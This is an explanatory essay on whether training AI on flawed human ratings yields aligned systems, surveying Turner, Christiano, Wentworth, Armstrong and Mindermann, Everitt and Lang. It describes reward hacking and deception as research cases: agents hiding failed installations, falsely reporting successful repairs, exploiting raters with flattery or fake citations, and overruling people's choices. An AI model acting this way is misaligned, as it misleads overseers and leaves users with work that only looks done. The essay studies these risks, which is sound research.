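Turner denies that training on reward will generally produce an AI that aims at reward. His argument starts from the mechanics. In the simplest form of the methods he has in mind, called policy-gradient methods, the network's weights $\theta$ change after it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ by

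$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more probable next time, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the reward $R$ sets how far the weights move. The policy doesn't take $R$ as an input. It acts, the weights shift, and it then acts slightly differently. (More elaborate versions add a second network that learns to predict reward, and the two networks sometimes share weights, so the separation isn't always this clean.)

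Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the AI was presumably processing the trash, its own arm and the can, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the AI finds out about the button. Pressing it would turn the AI into a machine that presses buttons. But the AI makes decisions based on the dispositions to tidy up that earlier rewards built, and by that standard pressing the button is a bad plan because less trash would end up in the can. Turner thinks people mostly avoid stimulating their own reward circuits for the same reason. They have come to care about things like their dogs, and they don't want to become someone who no longer does.

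Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He thinks such agents are possible and that capable AIs may well have some weak interest in reward. But he rejects the inference that because training selects for high reward, it will produce an agent that wants reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in every training level is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner argues that mathematical proofs that a learner will converge on the highest-reward behaviour don't support the inference, because they rely on conditions that don't hold for real agents, such as trying every possible action at least once, which would soon lead a real AI to destroy itself.

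If Turner is right, a reward doesn't have to be safe to maximise, because the trained AI won't maximise it. Yudkowsky's claim that a perfect maximiser of human ratings would kill the raters could then be true but of little use for predicting how the trained AI will behave. Developers would then need to ask which ways of thinking each reward strengthens. In the dialogue, Wentworth described Turner's position as a hope that "inner misalignment would go in our favor", so that the AI ends up pursuing what its developers intended instead of what they rewarded.

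Turner's account doesn't remove the problem of raters' mistakes, however. When the software agent gets 0.9 for a false report, training strengthens whatever thinking produced the report. The result may be a bad habit if that thinking was about the software, but if it was about what the rater would like to read, training has strengthened what the pessimists fear. Turner accepts that training will strengthen thoughts about reward if they occur. He also allows that varied training might favour them, because the same thought about reward can help with both mazes and sonnets, while training on each task strengthens only the skills for that task.

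In 2022 he saw no more reason for an AI early in training to think about reward than about the blue wall of the room it was working in. By 2025 he thought that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, could supply thoughts about reward before reinforcement begins, and that RLHF "may well reinforce such thoughts". This is a large concession, because his original argument relied on those thoughts being absent at the start. He still regards the outcome as an empirical question.

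### Predicting the judge or judging as the judge does

Pretraining also gives a model human concepts, which optimists regard as its great advantage. Christiano illustrated the issue in 2015 with a program that learns to label videos from examples labelled by people. The program might learn to predict the label a person would give, or it might learn to recognise things roughly as people do and apply that ability directly to the video.

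The two programs agree on ordinary videos but can disagree on one that shows only a line of text offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. The program that predicts people's answers may label it "apple", because some people would take the money, while the program that judges as people do would detect text and no fruit. If a powerful search used the predictor to find the videos most certain to be labeled "apple", it would turn up bribes, threats and tricks.

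Christiano suggested that the outcome depends partly on what kind of simplicity the learning process favours. A search for short computer programs would tend to find the predictor, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the direct judge. This is roughly because a short program can run long enough to simulate a whole person, but a small circuit has no room to do so. Neural networks are closer to circuits, which is mildly encouraging, though the largest ones have plenty of room for a model of a rater.

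He returned to the contrast in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), where he imagines an AI that learns both to make money and to answer questions about the world, with training answers only for questions that people can answer reliably. He hopes it will learn to report honestly what it knows. For example, if it buys a stock because it has inferred that a merger is coming, it should mention the merger when asked. But it could do equally well in training by predicting what a person would say, and the difference would appear only on questions that people couldn't have answered.

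Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the predictor over honesty. If the training answers contain predictable errors, the predictor scores better by reproducing them. And an AI whose work already involves predicting people can reuse that ability, while honest answers may require new machinery to translate the AI's knowledge into words. He was fairly optimistic about finding a way round these two problems but thought there were many others. He also reported that a large share of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had talked to were counting on some method to make capable models generalise in the honest way.

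### Using human values to predict the ratings

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth himself described how alignment might go well. He starts from networks trained only to predict unlabelled data. Many of them develop a simple internal representation of "tree", such as the activity of one neuron. He considers "tree" a natural abstraction because it summarises the information about a tree that matters to things far away from it. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of such networks would also contain a simple representation of human values.

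Developers then train a second system on some flawed record of what people want, such as ratings, and give it access to the first network. The easiest way to predict the ratings may be to use the representation of human values already in that network. If so, the second system would be using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy", as Wentworth puts it, and would judge as people do.

The plan works only if the ratings are good enough that human values explain them well, yet noisy enough that the system never discovers it could do better by modelling the raters and their mistakes. Random noise helps because it hides the difference between these two explanations, but systematic errors reveal it, and they do so sooner when there are more ratings. Wentworth warned that there might be no level of quality that meets both conditions, and he expected most of the objectives that people actually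 use not to meet them.

Even if a network had the representation of values, he put the chance of success by this route at only 10–20%. Multiplying this by the 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He expected the plan to fail mainly through deception, which need not be deliberate. If developers try many systems and keep the ones that seem to do what people want, they are selecting for systems that look good. The plan is attractive because an AI that really pursued human values could help design its successors without passing on a slightly worse copy of those values each time.

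### Simplicia and Doomimir

The writer Zack Davis wrote a series of dialogues in which Simplicia makes the case for pretraining against a pessimist called Doomimir. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), Doomimir compares a language model to a captured alien whom people force to act in a play. The alien may learn to play an obedient servant perfectly, but the director can't tell from her lines whether she will rebel after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien already had her own goals when she arrived, whereas a language model is a curve fitted to data that consist of people doing things in human ways.

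In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia cites evidence that a network can learn the intended rule by fitting data. Researchers trained a small network on 80% of the sums in arithmetic modulo 59, which works like a clock face with 59 hours. Countless other rules fit the same sums, yet the network learned a proper method of addition and got the remaining 20% right. Doomimir accepts this for arithmetic but not for goodness. He says a model of a nice person is useful for predicting what a nice person would say, and so for getting people to press thumbs-up, but he sees no reason why it should end up in control of the AI. He compares this to your beliefs about what your boss wants taking control of your brain. Simplicia objects that the comparison assumes an agent who exists apart from the model and consults it, and she says a language model has no such separate agent.

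In the discussion that followed, Wentworth took over the part of Doomimir, noting that he was playing a character and wouldn't necessarily say all of it himself. Davis, as Simplicia, argued that the KL penalty lets RLHF adjust a pretrained model only a little. The robot hand in front of the camera, by contrast, came from a network with no pretraining. When Davis asked GPT-4 how to get good ratings, it listed "Offering Incentives for Mislabeling" among eight ideas, but it didn't go around bribing people. She thought it could reason about bribery because people write about it, and that this was different from wanting high ratings.

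How much protection the penalty gives depends on what the starting model already does. Return to the failed repairs that nobody can check, where a false report earns 0.6 more than an honest one. Suppose the starting model makes such false reports 10% of the time and training raises this to 50%. The KL divergence is then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.05, while the average rating rises by 0.24. Suppose a threat to the rater would earn the same 0.6, but the starting model makes threats only once in a million answers. Raising that rate to 50% gives a divergence of about 6.2 and a penalty of 0.62, twice the 0.30 that the threats would earn. The penalty therefore works well against behaviour that is rare in human writing and poorly against ordinary overclaiming and flattery. A later reply in Doomimir's voice added that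 threats and promises aren't especially rare on the web, so staying close to web text doesn't guarantee safety.

Wentworth's main reply was that pretraining makes raters' mistakes easier to predict. A model trained on internet text can predict what people find convincing, which false beliefs are common and how seldom anyone checks a citation. He saw no reason why this training should favour models that don't exploit these weaknesses. He thought models don't try to bribe raters because bribes don't work very well. He recalled a Scout exercise in which each participant tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Two people succeeded, one by paying a dollar and the other, Wentworth himself, by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise was over. Threats and empty promises failed. He expected a model that exploits its raters to tell them popular falsehoods, support these with citations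 that look solid, and recommend things whose drawbacks appear years later.

Raters wouldn't notice most of this, and Wentworth used that point to answer Simplicia's other reassurance, that people can study these models and correct them as they go. She had cited an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries when it moved a little from its starting point and liked them less when it moved far. He answered that this experiment also relied on human preference, so it couldn't reveal the cases in which people are wrong. That seems right about this experiment, but it doesn't apply to experiments in which the researchers can check the answers better than the raters could.

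They also disagreed about noisy labels. Networks can learn to read handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty random ones, so Simplicia wondered why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, so the right digit, with about three, is still the most common label. Wentworth pointed out that when the researchers concentrated the errors on one wrong label and made it as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. The experiment therefore supports Simplicia about mistakes that a minority of raters make, but it supports Wentworth about cases where 70% of raters prefer the confident wrong answer.

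Later training may also weaken what the model learned in pretraining. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives the example of an AI with something like human empathy that has to work through ten million calculus problems. If the AI spends some of its effort wondering whether this is the best thing to be doing, its empathy will lose out to a stranger objective that keeps it focused on the calculus. Ratings can also reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Davis's arithmetic example doesn't do much to answer these concerns, because its training data never penalized the correct rule.

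In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the third dialogue, Simplicia asks why progress at making machines behave like people shouldn't count as progress on alignment. A reader complained that Simplicia hadn't understood Doomimir's reason for discounting this progress, which is that an AI trying to please its raters would show it too.

### Generalising just far enough

Tyre noticed that his hope required the AI to generalise, but only up to a point. Suppose training teaches it that stabbing or shooting a human is very bad. If it learns only the particular cases, it might avoid stabbing someone with a pine-handled knife but still use a birch-handled one to get what it wants. Tyre would like it to learn something like "violating a person's bodily autonomy is very bad". But the same examples also fit "do whatever the raters score highly", and an AI that generalises that far would treat the ban on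 stabbing as merely a fact about what raters currently dislike.

| What the AI learns | Stabbing with an unfamiliar knife | Locking the real raters into thumbs-up suits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the particular acts that raters punished | Allowed | Allowed, unless training punished that very act |
| Respect people's bodies | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do whatever the raters will score highly | Forbidden while raters can object | Allowed once the AI controls the scores |

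As long as raters punish every violation of people's bodies, the ratings don't push an AI from respecting people's bodies towards pleasing raters, because both rules recommend the same acts. The ratings favor pleasing raters when raters approve of a violation, for instance because a film shows a calm patient and leaves out that the patient refused the sedative. Raters probably misjudge confident prose far more often than they misjudge stabbings, so one might expect flawed ratings to damage an AI's honesty well before they damage its aversion to violence. But the AI could form a general aim of pleasing raters because of their mistakes about prose, and then apply it to everything, including violence.

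Pretraining helps somewhat because it gives a language model the ordinary human idea of respecting other people's bodies, but it also gives the model the equally ordinary idea of pleasing whoever is grading. Training might also favour the middle rule, because checking a plan for violence takes less computation than predicting a rater's opinion of it. But that advantage shrinks as models get larger, and it may be close to nothing for an AI that is modelling its raters anyway.

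Developers can sometimes settle such an ambiguity. Simplicia mentions an AI trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this, because the developers knew where the coin was. To separate goodness from approval in the same way, they would need cases where they know the raters are wrong, and they can't identify those cases from the ratings. Doomimir adds that with a very powerful AI, they would have to foresee the failure.

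*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on a wider range of situations in advance. These could include decisions about whether to escape human control, how to run the world if the chance arises, and how an AI should think about its own goals. This might help an ethical judgement generalize further than examples about knives would. It could also backfire if the AI reasons well enough to see the training as a kind of lie.

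Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful about plain prohibitions. He argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that they need to hold only in the situations an AI actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue. So the AI doesn't need a perfect theory of bodily autonomy, and developers can make the prohibitions more likely to hold by limiting its chances to go rogue. But he grants that an AI with some long-term aims might still look for the nearest plan that its prohibitions permit. Respect for people's bodies, for example, wouldn't stop it from quietly rewriting the database of ratings. His argument also doesn't rule out an AI that only pretends to have the prohibitions, or show that genuine ones will carry over correctly the first time it matters.

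## The view that goodness can be recovered only if the raters' mistakes are understood

Researchers in reward learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, tend to ask first whether the ratings contain enough information to separate what people value from the mistakes they make. They call goodness identifiable if the data determine what it is. If two different accounts of goodness predict exactly the same ratings, it is not identifiable, because no learner, however capable, can choose between them from the ratings alone. This work has led to the view that goodness can't be identified from ratings alone, but sometimes can be if the learner also has a correct account of how raters err.

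Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that if developers know the rater believed the robot hand in front of the camera had grasped the ball, they can credit the thumbs-up to grasping instead of to what the hand really did. The rater's mistake remains, but it no longer misleads anyone who knows about it. This doesn't settle whether the trained policy then pursues goodness or only the score.

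### Splitting choices into values and mistakes

Take again the 70% of raters who prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Let $d$ be how much more they value the confident answer, $k$ how their choices follow their values (1 if they tend to choose what they value more, −1 if they tend to choose what they value less), and $b$ the pull of a confident style on their choices. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula then gives

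$$P(\text{confident}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(kd+b)}}$$

| Account of the raters | $d$ | $k$ | $b$ | Predicted share choosing the confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value the confident answer more | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| They value the right answer more, but confidence sways them | −0.85 | 1 | 1.70 | 70% |
| They value the right answer more, but tend to pick what they value less | −0.85 | −1 | 0 | 70% |
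| They value both equally and choose by style | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 70% |

A system would give people confident wrong answers if built on the first account and right answers if built on the second. Collecting more ratings of the same pair would not rule out any of the four accounts.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function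 is.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer or in more places can't help. Some older problems in reward learning are different, because an observer can solve them by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

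Any set of data fits countless theories, and people normally deal with this by preferring the simplest. One might hope that the simplest split of behaviour into values and planner would be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and found three absurd pairs that are about as short as any pair can be:

- The person values nothing and acts by rote.
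- The person values doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational about it.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

A programmer could write any of the three by adding a few lines to a description of the person's behaviour. The true pair must also contain that description, since running its planner on its values produces the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the absurd pairs. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact negation, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The first and third rows of the table differ by this reversal.

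Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer, because a true account would have to specify how far each bias moves each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those shoppers has to include details like these in its description of their mistakes. The absurd accounts can leave them out because they never separate mistakes from preferences.

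The argument is probably weakest where it depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter name for the true account, choosing the simplest account would yield the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and set such languages aside as unreasonable. But Wentworth's hope in *Alignment By Default* was roughly that a pretrained network would be a language of this kind. A network trained on a great deal of text about people's aims and mistakes may easily express "they wanted the truth and fell for the confident tone". If so, the theorem doesn't refute his hope, but it suggests that the help would come from the human judgements about values and mistakes in the training text, not from the ratings.

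Mistaken beliefs cause the same trouble as mistaken planning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a full house. Judging by the cards, she will probably win, so she seems to want the money. But her opponent has been betting as if he held the one hand that beats hers. If she goes by his behavior, she expects to lose, and she may be calling because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him with a big win. Opposite values, combined with opposite beliefs about who is winning, lead to the same call. Reading the procedure in her head could show which explanation is right, provided one already knew what its parts referred to.

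### Judging a situation from outside it

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each state of its world. A corruption function may change the true reward before the agent observes it. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward.

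They measured an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards and acted optimally. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which a state worth $r$ is worth $1-r$ and the corruption makes up the difference, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for cakes.

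It is unrealistic to assume that anything is possible, so Everitt and colleagues made the problem much easier. They assumed that at most two states were corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards were common. In the worst case, with 100 states that might be corrupt, an agent that pursued observed reward could still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run. So could an agent that treated observed reward only as evidence about true reward, which many people would expect to be safe. After visiting every state, the agent has one observed reward for each and cannot tell which are false. It settles on the state that looks best to it, and in one of the worlds it cannot rule out, that state is corrupt and nearly worthless.

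This changes if the agent can get information about a state from somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives false readings.

| What the agent can observe | Readings | True values that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's value, only from inside it | 0 in the first, 1 in the second | (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Both values from either state | (0, 1) in both | (0, 1) |

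In the second row, any other answer would require the readings from both states to be false. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can judge every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that might be corrupt. With $2q+1$ judgements, at least $q+1$ are right, so the majority answer is the true reward.

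This condition suits faults that depend on where a judgement is made, such as a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that an irrational human probably needs different assumptions, and raters' systematic errors show why. Raters who prefer confident prose will prefer it wherever they judge it, so if $2q+1$ raters share that preference, a majority vote won't correct it. Correcting it takes a judgement whose errors have a different cause. For the software agent, a customer who runs the program a week later adds much more than a second rater who reads the same report.

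### Raters who see only part of what happens

The corruption in that model could be anything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assumed something more specific, that raters go wrong only because they don't see everything. Their model has four steps:

1. The agent produces a sequence of events $s$, which is really worth $G(s)$ to the rater.
2. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file.
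3. From the observation $o$ the rater forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might have happened.
4. The rater judges the observation by its expected worth under that belief, and chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula.

Developers who use ordinary RLHF assume that the rater saw everything. With unlimited data, the reward model then learns

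$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

which is how good the events look, and training pushes the policy to make this as large as possible.

The rater overestimates a sequence if it looks better than it is, and underestimates it if it looks worse. Averaged over everything a policy does, how good it looks minus how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose the policy that is really best and the policy that looks best are different, and neither is best by the other's measure. The best-looking policy then looks better than the really best one but is worse, so the difference between how it looks and how good it is must be larger. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, its average underestimate lower, or both.

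Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

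Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. CUDA is worth 10 if the installation works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log, and the rater dislikes a hidden failure by an extra amount $r$. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks with probability $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. An open failure lowers the judgement by 5 and a hidden one lowers it by $p_H(5+r)$, so hiding failures looks better whenever

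$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

At $r=1$ the threshold is five sixths, so a rater who suspects a hidden failure behind 80% of silent logs would still train the agent to hide failures. In simulations with artificial raters, the trained agent switched from hiding to open logging where the formula predicted.

When raters are more suspicious, the other failure occurs. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. At $p_H = 0.9$ and $r=1$, stopping looks so much like a hidden failure to raters that the trained agent attempts the CUDA installation without hiding the result, which is worth −2.5 on average.

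### The software agent again

The same model applies to the agent that repairs software. Half the repairs have failed on the tasks nobody can check. Suppose a working repair, truthfully reported, is worth 1, an honest report of failure is worth 0.3, and a false report of success is worth 0. The rater gives every report of success 0.9, the score they would give if they believed 90% of such reports were true.

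| Policy on the unchecked tasks | Real worth | How it looks | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report honestly | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Always report success | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Always reporting success is deceptive inflation, because it is worse but looks better to the rater, who overestimates it. The rater's belief is not foolish, since an honest agent's reports of success would all be true and 90% would be too low.

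Scepticism does remove the incentive to lie, but it leads to overjustification, in which the agent makes its work less valuable in order to prove its success. Suppose the rater believes only 20% of bare reports of success, and the agent can attach a demonstration that it can't fake but that takes up time worth 0.2. A false report now gets a rating of 0.2, less than the 0.3 for admitting failure, so the agent no longer gains by lying. But a bare truthful report of success also gets 0.2, while a demonstrated success is worth 0.8 and gets 0.8. The trained agent therefore demonstrates every success, and the average worth of its work drops from 0.65 to 0.55.

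### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Developers might try to correct for all this. Suppose they know that the rater believes 90% of success reports. Write $W$ for the worth of a truthful report of success and $F$ for that of a false one. The rating of 0.9 tells them that

$$0.9\,W + 0.1\,F = 0.9$$

One solution is $W=1$ and $F=0$, which makes a false report worse than an honest admission, rated 0.3. Another is $W=F=0.9$, which makes a false report far better than an admission. Adding any amount to $W$ and subtracting nine times that amount from $F$ leaves every rating the same. So knowing exactly how the rater errs isn't enough here, because the rater only judges the mixture.

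Lang and colleagues showed that, in general, if the raters' beliefs are known, unlimited comparisons determine the true worth of events up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and up to what they call the ambiguity, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$. The first part, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change in worth that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes. The second, $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$, restricts these to changes that could come from assigning a value to each state and adding up the values over the sequence of states.

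The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two cases. A rater who strongly prefers suppressed messages could have given the same ratings. A policy trained on that interpretation would hide its failures, even though the developers had modelled the rater correctly.

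In a small test with artificial raters, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the raters' beliefs into account. Across four settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version's one failure came from the ambiguity. One of its three successes also had an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck, so the theory explains the other two. The corrected version was also given the raters' exact beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

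For the software agent, the rater can check the results on the other 90% of tasks, where a working repair gets a rating of 1. If we assume that a working repair is worth the same whether or not anyone can check it, then $W=1$, and the equation gives $F=0$. The ratings on the checked tasks supply the missing information only under that assumption.

### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré turned this solution into a general condition. They found it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole sequences of events, so in their model a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security hole. An outcome's worth is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater judges an outcome by the features it seems to have, which may differ from its actual features.

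In one example, a rater looks at four pieces of code, only one of which contains a security hole, and the rater misses it. Because the rater never believes that a hole is present, the ratings would be the same whether the rater liked or disliked holes. Adding a fifth piece of code with a hole that the rater notices fixes the problem. The rater still misses the first hole, but developers who know what the rater noticed can now work out the value of each feature and apply it to the code the rater misjudged.

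The ambiguity disappears if one can build the true features of every possible outcome by adding and subtracting the sets of features that raters believed they saw. Roughly, raters must sometimes notice each thing that matters, and not always alongside the same other things. Tyre's trillion happy people would fail this test because all of them are conscious.

Developers can't be expected to know exactly what raters believe. Lang and Forré proved that developers can instead use a single broader model, as long as it can represent the true values and the resulting ratings, whatever these turn out to be. If this broader model leaves no ambiguity, the values it yields are correct. But it allows at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and often more. In one example, a hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid, and the rater looks from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower. A broad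 model leaves no ambiguity if it assumes that mirrored and rotated positions are worth the same, but leaves some without that assumption.

They also sketch a way to build such a model from language models. One capable network reads everything the agent did. A second reads only what the rater saw and should understand it no better than the rater does. Developers might achieve this by prompting the second network to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier, weaker version of the first. They would train a simple readout on the second network's internal activity to predict the ratings, then attach that readout to the first network. The paper doesn't test this, and it describes giving the second network the rater's blind spots as the most speculative part. A network that is better than people at spotting security holes may still represent them internally when told to think like a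 person.

### How wrong the model of the rater can be

Any real model of raters will contain errors, which can carry over to the inferred worth. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the beliefs attributed to raters is small enough, the error in the inferred worth is at most proportional to it. The factor of proportion can be large, and it grows as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous, meaning that raters can barely tell two things apart.

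The software agent shows how much this matters. Suppose the developers know that $W=1$ but have only an estimate, $\hat q$, of the share of success reports that the rater believes. They infer

$$F = \frac{0.9-\hat q}{1-\hat q}$$

| Estimated share $\hat q$ | Inferred worth of a false report | Compared with 0.3 for honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | −0.25 | Worse |
| 90% (correct) | 0 | Worse |
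| 88% | 0.17 | Worse |
| 85% | 0.33 | Better |

An error of five percentage points in the estimate of raters' trust is enough to make lying look better than honesty. The formula magnifies the error because it divides by $1-\hat q$, the small probability that the rater gives to a lie. The more raters trust a system, the more precisely developers need to measure that trust. Trust probably varies between people and changes as a system gains a reputation, so this seems to me a serious practical obstacle to the approach.

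Raters also hold beliefs about what the agent will be able to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. A rater who imagines a perfect driver will prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may drive imperfectly and go over the edge. In a simplified version, the safe option yields nothing and the risky one leads to a choice between a win and an equal loss. Preferring the risky option is right only if the trained agent will choose the win more than half the time.

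Researchers added the rater's beliefs about the agent's abilities to the usual preference formula, and proved a limit on how much mistaken beliefs can reduce performance. In simulations, performance was usually highest when the assumed abilities were closest to their theoretical ideal, which reflects what the agent can achieve after training and often falls short of perfection. In a study with human participants, priming people with different ideas of the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Developers could therefore also correct raters' beliefs beforehand, which may be easier than estimating those beliefs and subtracting their effects afterwards.

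### Who decides which judgements are mistakes

All these methods need somebody to say what counts as an error. In the first example, developers could try to measure how much a confident tone sways raters by showing them two equally correct answers that differ only in tone. If 85% chose the confident one, $b$ would be about 1.70, and developers would conclude, as in the second row of the table, that raters value the right answer but are swayed by confidence. But this assumes that liking confidence is a mistake. Someone who thinks a confident manner is part of a good answer would count it among the raters' values, and no further ratings could prove them wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are can, by itself, establish how they ought to be.

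Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest that the assumptions required may be modest. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce that agreement, so people must share further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Developers might write down a few of these and learn the rest from data. One attempt cited in the paper starts by assuming that people are nearly rational, then adjusts to fit their systematic departures from rationality.

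Another reply follows the working definition of goodness and lets the raters decide what counts as a mistake. A judgement is a mistake if the rater would withdraw it on learning the facts. This test works well for the robot hand and the false repair report. Lang and colleagues take a similar approach, counting false beliefs about what happened as errors but not the rater's values. The test works less well for a confident tone, which can sway even a rater who has seen everything. People's views of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

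Lang and Forré also point out that a model of the rater could have just one feature, "goodness", and record how much of it each outcome has and how much the rater thinks it has. That model would fit perfectly, but writing it down would require already knowing what is good. Modelling raters is useful only where it is easier to describe what they notice and believe than what is good. That is plausible when they judge a log file with missing lines, but much less so when they judge advice whose drawbacks appear years later.

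Learning to separate people's values from their mistakes would create a new danger, because the system would have a reason to overrule people whenever it thought they were mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in their framework, an agent serves an imperfectly rational person's values better by taking over that person's choices, if only to make those choices perfectly rational. They concede that the framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. If people value making their own decisions, including some bad ones, an account of their values that leaves this out is seriously wrong.

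## Whether a mostly correct signal survives strong optimisation

Even when developers don't know what mistakes their raters make, they can still rely on the raters' approval as a good guide to what is good. People disagree about what happens when a system searches hard for whatever gets the most approval. It might find very good options, because most of what people approve of is good, or it might find the rare options that people approve of by mistake and produce those again and again.

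### Why networks can ignore so many wrong labels

Simplicia took her evidence about noisy labels from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). Their experiment went well past twenty random labels for each correct one. At a hundred to one, only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, yet the best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. The right digit was still slightly more common than any other label, and a network with enough data can learn from that difference. With more noise, the network needed more correctly labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when each came with ten random labels and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

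In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain networks trained with this kind of noise can eventually do as well as any classifier could, provided the chance of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. This limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a choice between two answers, so it is exceeded when 70% of raters prefer the confident wrong answer.

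Both results also assume that the errors don't depend on the individual image. If they do, wrong labels can be rare overall and still outnumber the correct labels for some kinds of image. Suppose annotators label every seven with a bar through it as a four, and barred sevens make up 1% of the images. Then 99% of all labels are right, but every barred seven the network sees is labelled as a four.

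Errors on 1% of images lower a digit classifier's accuracy by one percentage point, because the classifier has no control over which images it gets. A policy chooses its own outputs, so if 1% of possible outputs mistakenly get the highest scores, training can make them most of what the policy produces.

### Tyre's reading habit

People often quote Goodhart's law here, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argued that the law is about generalisation rather than approximation. A measure that is slightly off everywhere does little harm, as the $2C$ bound shows. The harm comes from situations where the measure no longer tracks what it stood for.

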